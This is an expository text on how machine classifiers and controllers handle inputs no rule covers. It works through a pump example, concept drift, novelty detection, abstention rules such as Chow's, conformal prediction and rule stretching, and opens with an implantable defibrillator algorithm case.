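Abbott's newer devices include an algorithm called VF Therapy Assurance, which uses the far-field channel to find fibrillation that ordinary detection would miss. It treats a weak signal, or a gap of more than two seconds, as a sign that the device may be missing beats. If other signs also suggest a dangerous rhythm, the algorithm changes the rules for the rest of the episode:

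- It lowers the rate threshold by adding 100 milliseconds to the longest interval that the device would normally treat, up to 400 milliseconds (150 beats per minute).
- It needs only six fast intervals to detect fibrillation.
- It needs seven slow intervals, instead of the usual five, to end the episode.
- It moves straight to a shock instead of first trying to correct the rhythm by pacing.

*A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* (Matsumoto, Shimeno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 58-year-old woman whose ICD had misclassified an arrhythmia of the upper chambers as ventricular fibrillation. To prevent needless shocks, her doctors reduced the number of slow intervals needed to end an episode from five to three. She later had real ventricular fibrillation, and the first shock failed. Her heart's signal weakened, and the device counted three slow intervals and classified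 the episode as over while the fibrillation continued.

VF Therapy Assurance then responded to two weak far-field beats, and a second shock restored her normal rhythm. Matsumoto and colleagues simulated the episode without the algorithm and found that the device would have classified the episode as over, even with the original limit of five. They think she would probably have died without the algorithm. Afterwards, they restored that limit and made the device more sensitive to weak beats.

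Wilkoff and colleagues estimated the wider effect by simulating the algorithm on recordings from 20,000 devices. It produced a new or earlier appropriate shock in 53 devices and an inappropriate one in 14. They considered the appropriate shocks clinically important in 44 of the 53 devices, because the other arrhythmias might have ended without a shock. By the comparison of harms used for the pump, the algorithm is worthwhile unless a needless shock does more than about three times as much harm as missing a needed one.

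Abbott funded the study, and four of its nine authors worked for the company. The simulation could not show whether any shock would have worked. It may understate the benefit, because it used stored recordings and so missed any fibrillation the devices never recorded.

In eight of the 14 devices, the inappropriate shock came from noise or other signals that the device counted as heartbeats. The other six would have given a shock for a fast rhythm from the upper chambers, and five of those six had some or all of the tests for such rhythms switched off. The algorithm can also deliver a shock for a rhythm that doctors had chosen only to monitor. Brignoli and colleagues mention one patient who received a shock for a tachycardia below the programmed treatment rate. The doctors who reported the case thought the shock might have been inappropriate.

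## How the noise label fails when conditions change

Suppose mechanics investigated hundreds of unmatched pump readings and found that about 1% came from real hazards. At that share, ignoring them all was cheaper than stopping the pump for each one, so the engineer was right to make noise the default label. If the plant later changes, that default can become wrong even though every rule and threshold stays the same. Such a change is called *drift*, which means that the situations a controller encounters, or what they mean, change over time.

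### A rising share of hazards

Take the earlier costs of $500 for a needless stop and $20,000 for a missed hazard. For every 1,000 unmatched readings, the two policies cost:

| Share of hazards | Ignore every reading | Stop for every reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200,000 | $495,000 |
| 5% | $1,000,000 | $475,000 |
| 20% | $4,000,000 | $400,000 |

When 1% of the readings are hazards, ignoring all the readings causes less than half as much loss as stopping, but at 20% it causes ten times as much. Ignoring them is still slightly better at 2.4%, but stopping is better at 2.5%.

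Hazards can become a larger share of unmatched readings when new hazards appear, as when the plant switches to a fluid that boils at the pump's inlet, or when disturbances become less frequent. Suppose the log normally records 1,000 unmatched readings a year, 990 from knocks and 10 from hazards. The plant then puts a rail around the pump, and the readings from knocks fall to 40. Hazards now make up 10 of 50 unmatched readings, or 20%. Ignoring them all still costs $200,000 a year, but stopping for each one now costs only $20,000, so treating unmatched readings as noise has become the more expensive default even though there are fewer of them.

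### What a run of readings can show

A single reading of 45 °C and 9 millimetres per second could come from a sensor glitch or from the new fluid, but several such readings in a row are much less likely to be glitches.

Suppose the vibration sensor is poor and glitches in one reading out of 100, with each glitch independent of the others. The probability that three readings in a row are all glitches is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The new fluid produces high vibration in every reading. Each unmatched reading is therefore 100 times as likely if the fluid has changed as if it hasn't, so it multiplies the odds of a change by 100. If those odds start at 1 to 10,000, they are 1 to 100 after one unmatched reading, 1 to 1 after two, and 100 to 1 after three.

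A controller that takes a reading every second would encounter a one-in-a-million coincidence, such as three glitches in a row, about every 12 days. Waiting for five in a row reduces this to about once in 320 years but allows two more seconds of shaking.

All of this assumes the glitches are independent, and sensor faults often aren't. A cable that has just slipped will probably still be loose a second later. Suppose glitches still affect 1% of readings, but another glitch follows 90% of them. The probability of three in a row is then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, which is 8,100 times the earlier figure, and the pump would have about 70 such runs a day. The engineer would have to wait for 89 in a row to bring the probability back down to one in a million. If the cable stays loose until someone tightens it, the run of glitches can outlast any number the engineer chooses.

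A second sensor helps less than it seems to when both sensors can fail from the same cause. Two independent sensors that each glitch in 1% of readings would glitch together in one reading out of 10,000. If half of each sensor's glitches come from a shared power supply, they glitch together in about one reading out of 200. On Air France 447, ice crystals probably blocked more than one airspeed probe at about the same time.

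A long run of noise labels rules out a passing knock, but it can't distinguish a loose cable from a new fluid. Both need somebody to look at the pump, so the controller can call a mechanic without knowing which it is. It would be wrong for the controller to report million-to-one odds against a sensor fault, because a loose cable could produce the same run.

### Programs that keep what they cannot explain

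A program can notice a run or other pattern in unmatched inputs only if it keeps them. OLINDDA, designed by Spinosa, de Carvalho and Gama (2009), clusters the inputs that its current model can't explain. A cluster counts as a concept only if it is compact and has enough members. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) write in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* that OLINDDA holds these inputs in a short-term memory, then either merges each cluster with a similar known one or adds it as new.

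For the pump, a cluster just above 7 millimetres per second might be an old condition that has shifted slightly, perhaps because the mounting has worn. A cluster around 9 would be a new condition. A few scattered knocks would form no cluster, and OLINDDA would treat them as noise. Unlike the pump's controller, OLINDDA therefore compares inputs with each other before labelling them noise.

In *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020) call the part of a program that handles unknown inputs the "novelty manager". It puts each input in a buffer or an ignored set, and later checks the quality of any clusters. It can return a poor cluster to the buffer to wait for more evidence.

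### How ECSMiner declares a new class

Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009), in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, describe a similar program, ECSMiner, in enough detail to follow. With the settings they used, it works like this:

1. It trains a new classifier on every 2,000 labelled records and keeps the best six. Each classifier summarises its training records as about 50 spheres.
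2. If a new record falls inside a sphere of any classifier, the program gives it a known class immediately.
3. If the record falls outside every sphere, the program puts it in a buffer.
4. For each buffered record, the program finds the average distance *a* to its 50 nearest neighbours in the buffer, and the average distance *b* to the 50 nearest records of the closest known class. The record's score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), which lies between −1 and 1. To save time, the program estimates the scores from clusters.
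5. If more than 50 buffered records score above zero for all six classifiers, the program declares a new class.

Suppose the shaking readings are on average 0.5 units apart and 4 units from the nearest known condition. Each scores (4 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. A stray knock 5 units from the other buffered readings and 4 units from a known condition scores (4 − 5) / 5 = −0.2.

Readings from a loose cable that always sends the same false value would also score well. Masud and colleagues assume that the records in a class are independent and that records close together probably come from the same source. The cable's readings share a source, so the program would declare them a new class, and somebody would still have to find out that a loose cable had produced them.

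The program must also classify each record before another 400 arrive. If it hasn't declared a new class by then, it assigns a known one. The record can still stay in the buffer until 2,000 more have arrived, so a new condition has to supply more than 50 of about 2,000 records, or 2.5%, to be declared a new class. A bearing that shakes the pump in short bursts, 1% of the time, would supply about 20. The program would silently misclassify each of them as a known class.

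Masud and colleagues tested ECSMiner on about 490,000 network connections, including 22 types of attack, and about 581,000 records of forest types. OLINDDA assumes a single normal class, so they adapted it for comparison in two ways. One version kept a separate model for each class, and the other kept a single model that absorbed every new class it found. With decision trees as the classifiers, the error rates were:

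| Program | New records missed (network / forest) | Known records called new (network / forest) |
|---|---|---|
| ECSMiner | 1.0% / 0.2% | 0.9% / 3.0% |
| OLINDDA, one model per class | 13.2% / 30.7% | 4.3% / 1.1% |
| OLINDDA, single model | 96.9% / 70.1% | 0.03% / 0.2% |

The single model did badly because every class it absorbed widened the region it counted as normal, until most later classes fell inside it. Plant operators could make the same mistake by widening the "run" rule after each unexpected event that proves harmless.

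ECSMiner received the true class of every record after a delay of 1,000 records, and retrained on the labelled records. But the pump's controller would learn the true cause of a reading only if a mechanic investigated it. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) lists six problems in classifying data streams, and says that researchers have addressed the late arrival of true labels least.

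### What a clustering program means by noise

Clustering programs can also have noise labels. Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996) introduced DBSCAN, which finds clusters by how closely points are packed, in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*. A point is a core point if there are enough points within a chosen radius of it, counting itself. For data with two measurements per point, they recommend a minimum of four. A core point's cluster includes every point within that radius and keeps growing through any other core points it reaches. DBSCAN labels any point outside every cluster as noise.

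DBSCAN labels a point as noise when the point belongs to no cluster at the chosen radius. The label doesn't indicate what caused the point, so it is closer to an unknown label than to the pump's noise label.

DBSCAN labels the first readings from every new condition as noise. When the pump first shakes, the reading at 45 °C and 9 millimetres per second has no neighbours, so it is labelled noise. It is still noise after the second and third readings. When a fourth arrives close to the others, the next run groups all four into a cluster. If the controller deleted each reading as soon as DBSCAN labelled it noise, the fourth would be as isolated as the first, and the cluster would never form.

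A condition with widely scattered readings takes longer to form a cluster. A failing bearing might shake the pump at anything from 8 to 30 millimetres per second, and a buffer that drops old readings may never hold enough of them close together. Masud and colleagues report that OLINDDA has a stricter limit and never recognises a new class that is more thinly spread than the normal one.

Ester and colleagues also let the user estimate what percentage of the points are noise, and the program uses that estimate to suggest a radius. If the user enters 10% and accepts the suggestion, DBSCAN labels roughly the most isolated tenth of the points as noise, whatever they are. The pump's engineer made much the same guess about the empty cells.

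### The OWADD experiments

In *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (May 2026), Komorniczak tested OWADD, a program that doesn't need to store whole records. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds familiar records more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a large error suggests something new.

OWADD keeps two copies of the network. One checks each batch of 200 records for drift by comparing 30 of its errors, chosen at random, with 30 earlier ones. If at least five of 15 such comparisons show a significant rise, it reports drift and retrains on the new batch. The other copy labels individual records as known or unknown. OWADD retrains this copy only on request, after someone confirms a new class, so that it doesn't gradually learn to accept novelties as normal.

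Komorniczak generated 1,950 artificial streams, each with 40,000 records and 50 measurements per record. Every stream began with two known classes, and three to nine new ones appeared later. In 150 of the streams, the task was to recognise individual records from new classes. These are the results for three of the five programs when five new classes appeared, at three degrees of separation between the classes. MINAS extends OLINDDA to handle several known classes.

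| Program | New records caught (low / medium / high separation) | Known records called unknown (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| OWADD | 42% / 73% / 92% | 19% / 18% / 16% |
| ECSMiner | 47% / 93% / 99.6% | 27% / 34% / 31% |
| MINAS | 6% / 33% / 80% | 3% / 3% / 3% |

Of the three programs, ECSMiner caught the most new records but also raised the most false alarms. It ran here without the later labels it received in the tests by Masud and colleagues. Komorniczak tuned the settings of all the programs for these streams beforehand, which an engineer can't do for a condition that hasn't happened yet.

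New classes made up 20% of the records in this test, far more than most hazards would. At medium separation, OWADD would detect about 145 of the 200 new records in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 142 of the other 800, so about half of its flags would be right. If the same rates held when only 1% of records were new, it would detect about 7 of the 10 new records in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 175 of the other 990, so about 4% of its flags would be right.

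Komorniczak did include rarer classes in the 1,800 streams used to test drift detection, where the new-class share was 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%. The program had to detect that the data had changed but didn't have to identify the new records. In the plotted results for 10%, 20% and 30%, new classes were easier to detect when they were more common, but at all three shares they were harder to detect than a shift in the known classes. The paper gives no separate figures for 5%, though the sampling suggests why that case is difficult. A batch of 200 would contain ten new records, and about one in five samples of 30 would miss all ten.

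Detection could also be slow. In streams with three new classes, the nearest alarm was an average of 12 batches from the change at low separation and 3.5 at high separation. At one reading a second, 12 batches would be 40 minutes of shaking. All the changes in these streams were sudden, and Komorniczak leaves gradual changes to later work.

### Drift that stays inside the rules

When the new classes lay close to the known ones, OWADD missed more than half of the new records. In the extreme case, a new condition gives exactly the same readings as an old one. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that programs that look for new clusters fail if the drift doesn't produce a new cluster or reach a new region.

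The fluid in the earlier example, which slowly dissolves the pump's seals, causes this kind of drift. The drift produces only wrong matches, so the buffer stays empty and a better clustering program wouldn't help.

Some drift can be detected even while every reading still matches a rule. If vibration creeps up from 4 to 6.5 millimetres per second, the same rule matches throughout, but more readings fall just below the limit of 7. Sethi and Kantardzic's own method, MD3, similarly tracks the share of inputs that fall in the region where a classifier is least certain, and treats a large change in either direction as a possible sign of drift. A rule-based controller could count how many readings fall close to each threshold, or how often each rule matches. Neither count would reveal the dissolving seals, because the readings stay the same.

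Only independent evidence about the true condition can show whether a noise label is correct, and that evidence can be expensive. Sethi and Kantardzic estimate that paying people to label 0.5% of the messages on Twitter would have cost $50,000 a day, though checking one pump costs much less.

### Counting unmatched inputs as an alarm

An automatic count of unmatched inputs would have revealed the boiling fluid, but somebody has to decide how high a count should raise an alarm. A fixed daily limit can miss a moderate rise that lasts, so engineers often add up the excess over several days. Sethi and Kantardzic describe a standard way to do this, the cumulative sum test, published by Page in 1954:

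M = max(0, previous M + today's count − allowance)

The alarm sounds when M passes a chosen limit. Suppose the pump usually has about five unmatched episodes a day, and the engineer sets the allowance at 8 and the limit at 10. If the counts on five days are 6, 4, 12, 13 and 11, M is 0, 0, 4, 9 and 12, and the alarm sounds on the fifth day. A fixed limit of 15 episodes a day would not have set off an alarm on any of the five days.

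The alarm will also react to harmless changes, such as building work next door. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that frequent false alarms waste experts' time and make them lose trust in the system. In security work, an attacker could trigger false alarms deliberately to use up the defenders' budget.

A steady count, however, is poor evidence that the noise default is still right. With 990 knocks and 10 hazards a year, 15 more hazards are enough to make stopping the better policy. They raise the yearly count from 1,000 to 1,015. If the episodes are independent, chance alone typically moves the count by about 32, so the alarm would almost certainly not go off. The guard rail would reduce the count, so the engineer would need a second test for an unexpected fall, and that test couldn't show whether the knocks or the hazards had become rarer.

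To find out, somebody has to periodically investigate a new sample of unmatched readings and re-estimate the share of hazards. Wrong matches never enter that sample, so they need a different check. A mechanic would have to inspect the pump even on days when every reading matches a rule. At $20 a visit, a weekly inspection would cost $1,040 a year, about a twentieth of the price of one set of ruined bearings.

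## Reporting unknown instead of choosing a class

The pump's controller could output "unknown" for unmatched readings instead of labelling them all as noise. Declining to choose a known class is called abstention. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that can abstain as a predictor, which picks a class, and a rejector, which withholds that choice when it is likely to be wrong.

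"Unknown" is never the true class, since the pump is either safe to run or it isn't. A program could therefore avoid every error by always abstaining. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, gives this as the reason for penalizing a learning program for abstentions as well as errors.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to abstain comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let a correct answer cost 0, an error 1 and an abstention d. If the most probable class has probability p, choosing it costs 1 − p on average, and every other class costs at least as much. Abstaining always costs d, so it is cheaper when

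1 − p > d, which is the same as p < 1 − d

With two classes, p is never below 0.5. Jiang (2026) points out in *Answer or Abstain* that the rule therefore never abstains if the penalty for abstaining is at least half the penalty for an error.

Suppose the pump's controller has to classify 1,000 readings as "safe" or "faulty", and its probabilities are accurate. The more probable class has a probability of 0.99 for 600 readings, 0.9 for 250, 0.7 for 100 and 0.6 for 50. If the controller answers every time, these groups should contain 6, 25, 30 and 20 errors. Here is what happens if it answers only above a threshold, with d = 0.2:

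| Lowest probability for an answer | Readings answered | Errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 81 | 8.1% | 81 |
| 0.65 | 950 | 61 | 6.4% | 71 |
| 0.8 | 850 | 31 | 3.6% | 61 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 86 |

A higher threshold gives fewer errors but also fewer answers. The total loss is lowest at a threshold of 0.8, which is 1 − d. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would avoid another 25 errors but add 250 abstentions, which contribute 50 to the loss.

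Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how many cases the program rejects at each threshold. The 100 readings at 0.7 should contain about 30 errors. Nobody has to identify the errors to get this figure, but the probabilities must be right.

The pump's two kinds of error have very different costs, which Chow's simple version ignores. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general version, which is to abstain when the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. With the earlier costs of $20,000 for a missed hazard, $500 for a needless stop and $20 for a mechanic's visit, running the pump is cheapest when the probability of a hazard is below 0.1%, and stopping it is cheapest above 96%. Between those probabilities, the controller should report unknown and call the mechanic, provided the mechanic arrives before any damage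 occurs.

### Probabilities with no data behind them

Chow's rule requires the probability that a class is right for a given input. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This may help if a program regularly overestimates the probability of one class, but it can't help much when no rule applies, because there may be no past cases to estimate probabilities from.

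If knocks caused 99% of the pump's past unmatched readings, the controller gives the noise label a probability of 0.99 for every unmatched reading, including those from the shaking caused by the new fluid. No threshold d can therefore separate the shaking from knocks. With d = 0.2, the controller still labels both "noise", and with d below 0.01 it abstains on both.

Jiang's results suggest that abstention is also less useful for some kinds of rule than others. Jiang considers programs that learn a rule from correctly labelled examples and may abstain on new inputs. If the rule is a single threshold, such as a temperature limit, the only doubtful inputs lie between the hottest safe example and the coolest dangerous one. Abstaining there adds little to the expected loss, and the benefit grows in proportion to the loss from an error. But a typical rule sets a range for each of several inputs,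 which together define a box, and a small box containing none of the recorded examples could lie almost anywhere between them. For boxes over two or more inputs, Jiang proves that once there are enough examples, abstaining reduces the worst-case expected loss only by a constant factor, however large the loss from an error.

### Too little evidence or conflicting evidence

A probability of 0.5 can come from a thousand similar readings that split evenly, or from having no similar readings. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call abstaining in the first case ambiguity rejection and abstaining in the second novelty rejection.

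Conformal prediction can distinguish a reading that fits several classes from one that fits none. For each class, the program calculates how strange the new reading would be if that class were correct. It then finds the share of all readings, including the new one, that are at least as strange, and keeps the class if that share exceeds a chosen level, such as 5%. If the share is 30% for "safe" and 1% for "faulty", the program outputs "safe". If the shares are 30% and 20%, it keeps both classes and abstains because the reading is consistent with both. If they are 2% and 1%, it keeps neither and abstains because the reading is unusual for both.

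With the level at 5%, the true class is among those kept 95% of the time. This guarantee assumes that the old and new readings were equally likely to arrive in any order, so it no longer holds if the fluid changes. The 95% applies to all outputs together, not to the single-class answers alone. An output with both classes always counts as right, and an empty one always counts as wrong. If half of the outputs contain both classes and none are empty, all the errors fall in the other half, so 10% of the single-class answers are wrong.

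### Why the two need different repairs

Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-support system applied to Law*, built a rule-based program that checks whether police may process or share data under EU law. The program advises a person rather than controlling a machine, but it reports its failures in more detail than most controllers do.

The researchers encode each article of a law as two rules. One tests whether the article applies to the situation, and the other tests whether the situation meets the article's conditions. Article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, for example, applies to sensitive data such as health records. Police may process these data only when strictly necessary and with safeguards, and only if the law authorises it, somebody's vital interests are at stake, or the person concerned has made the data public.

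If no article applies, the program reports that its rules don't cover the situation. If at least one article applies but the situation meets no article's conditions, the result is "indecisive", and the program asks the user for more facts. If the situation satisfies conflicting rules, such as a permission and a prohibition, the result is "contradictory". The program then asks the user which rule should prevail, stores the answer as a temporary rule, and submits it for an expert to confirm.

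For an indecisive case, the program has to work out which facts to ask for. A simple version stops at the first unmet condition, so a user who forgot to enter either the necessity or the legal authority would have to supply one and run the program again before learning that the other was missing too. An improved version sets aside each unmet condition and continues checking, so it can ask for all the missing facts at once.

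Asking for more facts makes sense when no rule matches, but in a contradictory case the facts already satisfy both rules. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues expect most contradictions to come from a wrongly encoded rule or a missing exception. If the pump's rules were "run at normal temperature" and "stop at high vibration", both would apply when the pump vibrated heavily at normal temperature, and the engineer would have to decide which rule takes priority. If the controller logged only "unknown", a mechanic might take the pump apart when the fault was in the rules.

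The legal program also has a default rule, which prohibits processing sensitive data unless the exception holds. The researchers added it because article 10 allows processing only under its conditions. Taken literally, the rule makes the program return "prohibited" when a fact is missing, without asking the user for it. The researchers have run only proof-of-concept tests, so nobody knows how often any of these outcomes would occur in practice.

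### Assigning belief to "don't know"

*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) presents FERL, a program that learns a tree of fuzzy rules and quantifies missing evidence. When a rule matches a record to degree 0.6, FERL divides 0.6 of the rule's belief among the classes, in the proportions found in the rule's training records, and assigns the other 0.4 to "don't know".

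Suppose one rule, whose training records were all safe, matches a reading to degree 0.6, and another, whose records were all faulty, matches it to 0.4. FERL combines them with Dempster's rule, which multiplies each part of one rule's belief by each part of the other's:

| | Faulty (0.4) | Don't know (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe (0.6)** | contradiction, 0.24 | safe, 0.36 |
| **Don't know (0.4)** | faulty, 0.16 | don't know, 0.24 |

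The combination rule discards the contradiction and divides the rest by 0.76, which gives 0.47 for safe, 0.21 for faulty and 0.32 for "don't know". FERL keeps every class whose belief trails the highest by no more than the "don't know" value. Faulty trails safe by 0.26, which is less than 0.32, so FERL keeps both classes and abstains. If the rules had matched to degrees of 0.8 and 0.2, faulty would have trailed by 0.71 with only 0.19 on "don't know", and FERL would have output "safe".

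FERL would also abstain if only the first rule matched, and only to degree 0.1. "Don't know" would then be 0.9, because there is hardly any evidence. In the first case there was evidence on both sides, but FERL discarded the 0.24 that recorded the conflict. If two rules match fully and contradict each other completely, discarding the conflict leaves nothing to divide. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (2025), which combines fuzzy rules in a similar way, then assigns all the belief to "don't know". A log would show the same result for a contradictory rule list as for an empty one, unless the controller also recorded the discarded amount. Paderborn University's *FR3*, a fuzzy version of the rule learner RIPPER, can express both conflict and ignorance in its decisions.

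Dempster's rule assumes that its sources are independent, but the nodes of a tree are not. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez combined all the nodes in a large tree, FERL counted the same evidence repeatedly, "don't know" fell to an average of 0.07%, and FERL almost never abstained. When they used only the tree's end points, "don't know" averaged 23%, and the classes FERL kept included the right one in 92% of cases, up from 81%. A more cautious way of combining the evidence raised this to 97%, but FERL then narrowed its output to a single class in only 24% of cases, down from 74%.

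The main tests used 30 public data sets on subjects such as credit, heart disease and spam. The largest version of FERL, with 143 rules on average, was 83.2% accurate. The best competing rule learner, FIGS, reached 80.6%, and FURIA, the program that stretches its rules to fit unmatched inputs, reached 78.5%. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, reached 81.1%, not significantly worse than FERL. Random forests, which are much harder to read, were more accurate than all of these, at 86.6%.

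### Inputs unlike the training data

A fuzzy rule can fully match an implausible input. For example, a pump temperature reading of 900 °C counts as fully "hot", even though the reading is probably wrong. FERL therefore limits each condition to the range of values in the rule's training records. Outside that range, the match falls to zero over a margin as wide as the range itself. If a rule's records had vibration from 1 to 6 millimetres per second, its match would start to fall above 6 and reach zero at 11. In a test on seven data sets with inputs outside the training range, this limit reduced the average total match from 100% to 7%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed.

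Inputs from a new class can also lie inside the old ranges. To test this, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez left one class at a time out of the training data. The rules wrongly matched inputs from the missing class, so the amount of "don't know" did not reveal them. For such inputs, FERL has a second score that checks whether the measurements a rule does *not* test look normal for that rule.

With each detector set to accept 95% of inputs from known classes, FERL's second score rejected 36.5% of inputs from the new class, and a method based on distance to the nearest training records rejected 31.3%. A detector based on how evenly a program spreads its probability across the known classes rejected only 4.0%. This detector, the closest of the three to Chow's rule, rejected new inputs no more often than inputs from known classes.

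The results vary a lot with the data. When a neural network had first translated the photographs into attributes such as colour, FERL rejected 57% of images of unfamiliar animals but only 10% of images of unfamiliar birds.

Another test, on seven data sets, added random disturbances to every measurement until accuracy fell to 50%. An ordinary conformal method, set to include the right class 90% of the time, included it only 55% of the time and still kept about one class per input. A version that used FERL's beliefs kept 4.1 classes on average, up from 1.35, and included the right one 77% of the time. This was still well short of 90%, but an operator could have seen from the larger number of classes that something had changed.

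### Warnings from past cases

In the 1990s, Compton, Preston and colleagues tested a much simpler warning in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*. They worked with ripple-down rules, which an expert builds up while the system is in use. Whenever the system gets a case wrong, the expert adds a rule that corrects it. The new rule applies only to cases that follow the same path through the earlier rules.

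For each path, the system also stores the range of every measurement it has seen there, including measurements that no rule tests. If a new case falls outside any of these ranges, the system still gives its conclusion but adds a warning. The expert then either accepts the conclusion, which widens the range, or adds a rule. Compton and colleagues mention a well-known and possibly invented expert system that diagnosed a man as pregnant from his laboratory results. With stored ranges, the first man to receive that diagnosis would have triggered a warning even though no rule mentioned sex. The method can therefore catch some cases that match the wrong rule, which a check for unmatched inputs would miss.

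The system was tested on 21,822 sets of thyroid results, starting with no rules and with a program in place of the human expert. When the program corrected every error, 8% of the errors came without a warning. When it corrected only the errors that came with a warning, as would happen in practice, 14% of all errors came without one. The system was wrong in 2.8% of cases, so about 0.4% of all cases were errors without a warning. It also gave unnecessary warnings in about 15% of cases, so roughly one warning in seven pointed to a real error.

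The method missed 19% of errors in a chess endgame and 28% in tic-tac-toe, where one square is not very informative without the other eight. In an earlier study, a human expert built 600 rules. Every error triggered a warning, but about 40% of cases triggered an unnecessary one.

Compton and colleagues examined 47 missed thyroid errors and found that nearly all involved several slightly abnormal results, each within its usual range, that together pointed to a different diagnosis. Storing pairs of values would catch more of these errors but would probably add false warnings. The number of missed errors also depends on whether the system separates the different rule paths to a conclusion. When it stored one range for each conclusion, pooling all the rules that led to it, it missed 52% of the errors.

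Some false warnings are easy to dismiss. For example, a high level of the hormone TSH is a sign of an underactive thyroid, so a record-high level is no reason to doubt that diagnosis. Compton and colleagues proposed a second set of rules to cancel such warnings but had not tested it. FERL's range limits would need a similar exception for the pump, since a temperature slightly above any on record is a better reason to stop it than to report "don't know".

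### Do frequent unknowns make a controller useless?

An operator might object that a controller which keeps reporting unknown isn't doing its job. Compton and colleagues considered unnecessary warnings in 40% of cases a major advance, because the expert would otherwise have had to check every case. The same rate would create a lot of new work at an unattended pump, where nobody was checking before.

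The objection is also right when unknowns are expensive to handle and hazards are rare. Suppose a controller flags 36.5% of hazards and 5% of harmless readings, as FERL does with its new classes. If each flag stops the pump and a needless stop costs $500, flagging is worthwhile only if more than about one reading in 290 is a hazard. If each flag instead brings a mechanic for $20, one in 7,300 is enough. When nobody can respond in time, the device still has to choose. A defibrillator, for example, must either give the shock or withhold it.

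The total number of unknowns is a poor measure of a controller. In the setting Heinzler studies, an adversary can insert unusual inputs, and abstaining counts against the learning program only when the input is ordinary. A plant could judge its controller in the same way, by counting unknowns only in weeks when a mechanic has confirmed that nothing is wrong. A burst of unknowns after a change of fluid shouldn't count against the controller.

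The count should also fall over time if someone deals with the reports. In Compton's system, a value that the expert has accepted doesn't trigger the same warning again. If nobody responds, the same harmless reading will produce a warning every time.

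## Guessing from the nearest rule and learning new rules

Instead of reporting "unknown" when no rule applies, a controller can work out an answer from its existing rules or add a new rule while it runs. Either way, the machine has something specific to do, but the answer may be wrong in a way the controller can't detect.

### Stretching the rules it has

In *Classifying uncovered examples by rule stretching* (2001), Eineborg and Boström proposed guessing from existing rules when none matches an input. The program removes from each rule every condition that the input fails. All the rules then match, though some have become very general. The program checks each shortened rule against the training records and uses the most accurate one.

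It measures accuracy as (p + 1) / (p + n + 2), where p is the number of matching records the shortened rule classifies correctly and n is the number it misclassifies. The added 1 and 2 keep a rule from getting a perfect score on little evidence. For example, a rule that matches two records and classifies both correctly scores 0.75.

Hühn and Hüllermeier point out that this takes a lot of computing, because the program may have to recheck every rule for each unmatched input and must store all the training records to do so. Preparing the scores in advance is not much easier, since a rule with ten conditions has more than a thousand shortened forms. Their own program, FURIA, uses the order in which it learned the conditions, on the assumption that it learned the most important ones first. It keeps only the conditions before the first one that the input fails, which leaves ten shortened forms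 to score in advance. The score is

(p + 1) / (p + n + 2) × (k + 1) / (m + 2)

where m is the number of conditions in the original rule and k is the number left. The second factor penalises rules that have lost many conditions.

Suppose the pump's engineer has 1,000 old records, all from before the fluid changed. The temperature was normal in 800 and warm in 100, and running the pump was right in all 900. In the other 100, the pump was hot and should have stopped. No record falls in a gap. The table shows the two methods' scores for the shaking pump, at normal temperature and high vibration, assuming FURIA learned the temperature condition first. It treats each named range as one condition, though FURIA counts the two ends of a range separately.

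| Original rule | Shortened rule | Records right / wrong | Original method | FURIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal and low: run | normal: run | 800 / 0 | 0.999 | 0.499 |
| warm and low: run | anything: run | 900 / 100 | 0.899 | 0.225 |
| normal and medium: run | normal: run | 800 / 0 | 0.999 | 0.499 |
| hot: stop | anything: stop | 100 / 900 | 0.101 | 0.034 |

Both methods keep the pump running, as the noise default did. The 0.999 measures only how safe it was to run a cool pump that wasn't shaking, because none of the 800 records behind it had high vibration. FURIA's penalty halves the score but doesn't change the answer, because FURIA uses the score only to rank the rules. Stopping can't win in any of the pump's three gaps, because the "hot" rule has only one condition and matches everything once that condition is removed.

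Stretching does better when the engineer has forgotten a combination. Suppose the list had separate rules to stop a hot pump at low vibration and at medium vibration, but none for a hot pump at high vibration. Removing the vibration condition gives "if hot, stop", which is right on all 100 hot records and scores 0.990 by the original method. The most general "run" rule scores 0.899, so stretching stops the pump. A default based on the most common class would have kept it running.

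### How well stretching works on test data

Hühn and Hüllermeier tested FURIA on 45 data sets, including five they made from German weather measurements. They split each one at random 100 times, learning rules from two-thirds of the records and testing them on the rest. On 42 of the 45 data sets, stretching gave better accuracy than predicting the most frequent class for unmatched records. Eineborg and Boström's version of stretching also gave better accuracy than that on 42, and the two versions were about equally accurate.

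The number of wins doesn't measure the size of the gains. In the median data set, the rules failed to match about 8% of the test records, so a better guess could change overall accuracy by only a few points. The extreme case was a survey of votes with 48 records and four classes, where the rules failed to match 77% of the test records. Stretching supplied most of the answers, and FURIA was right only 37% of the time.

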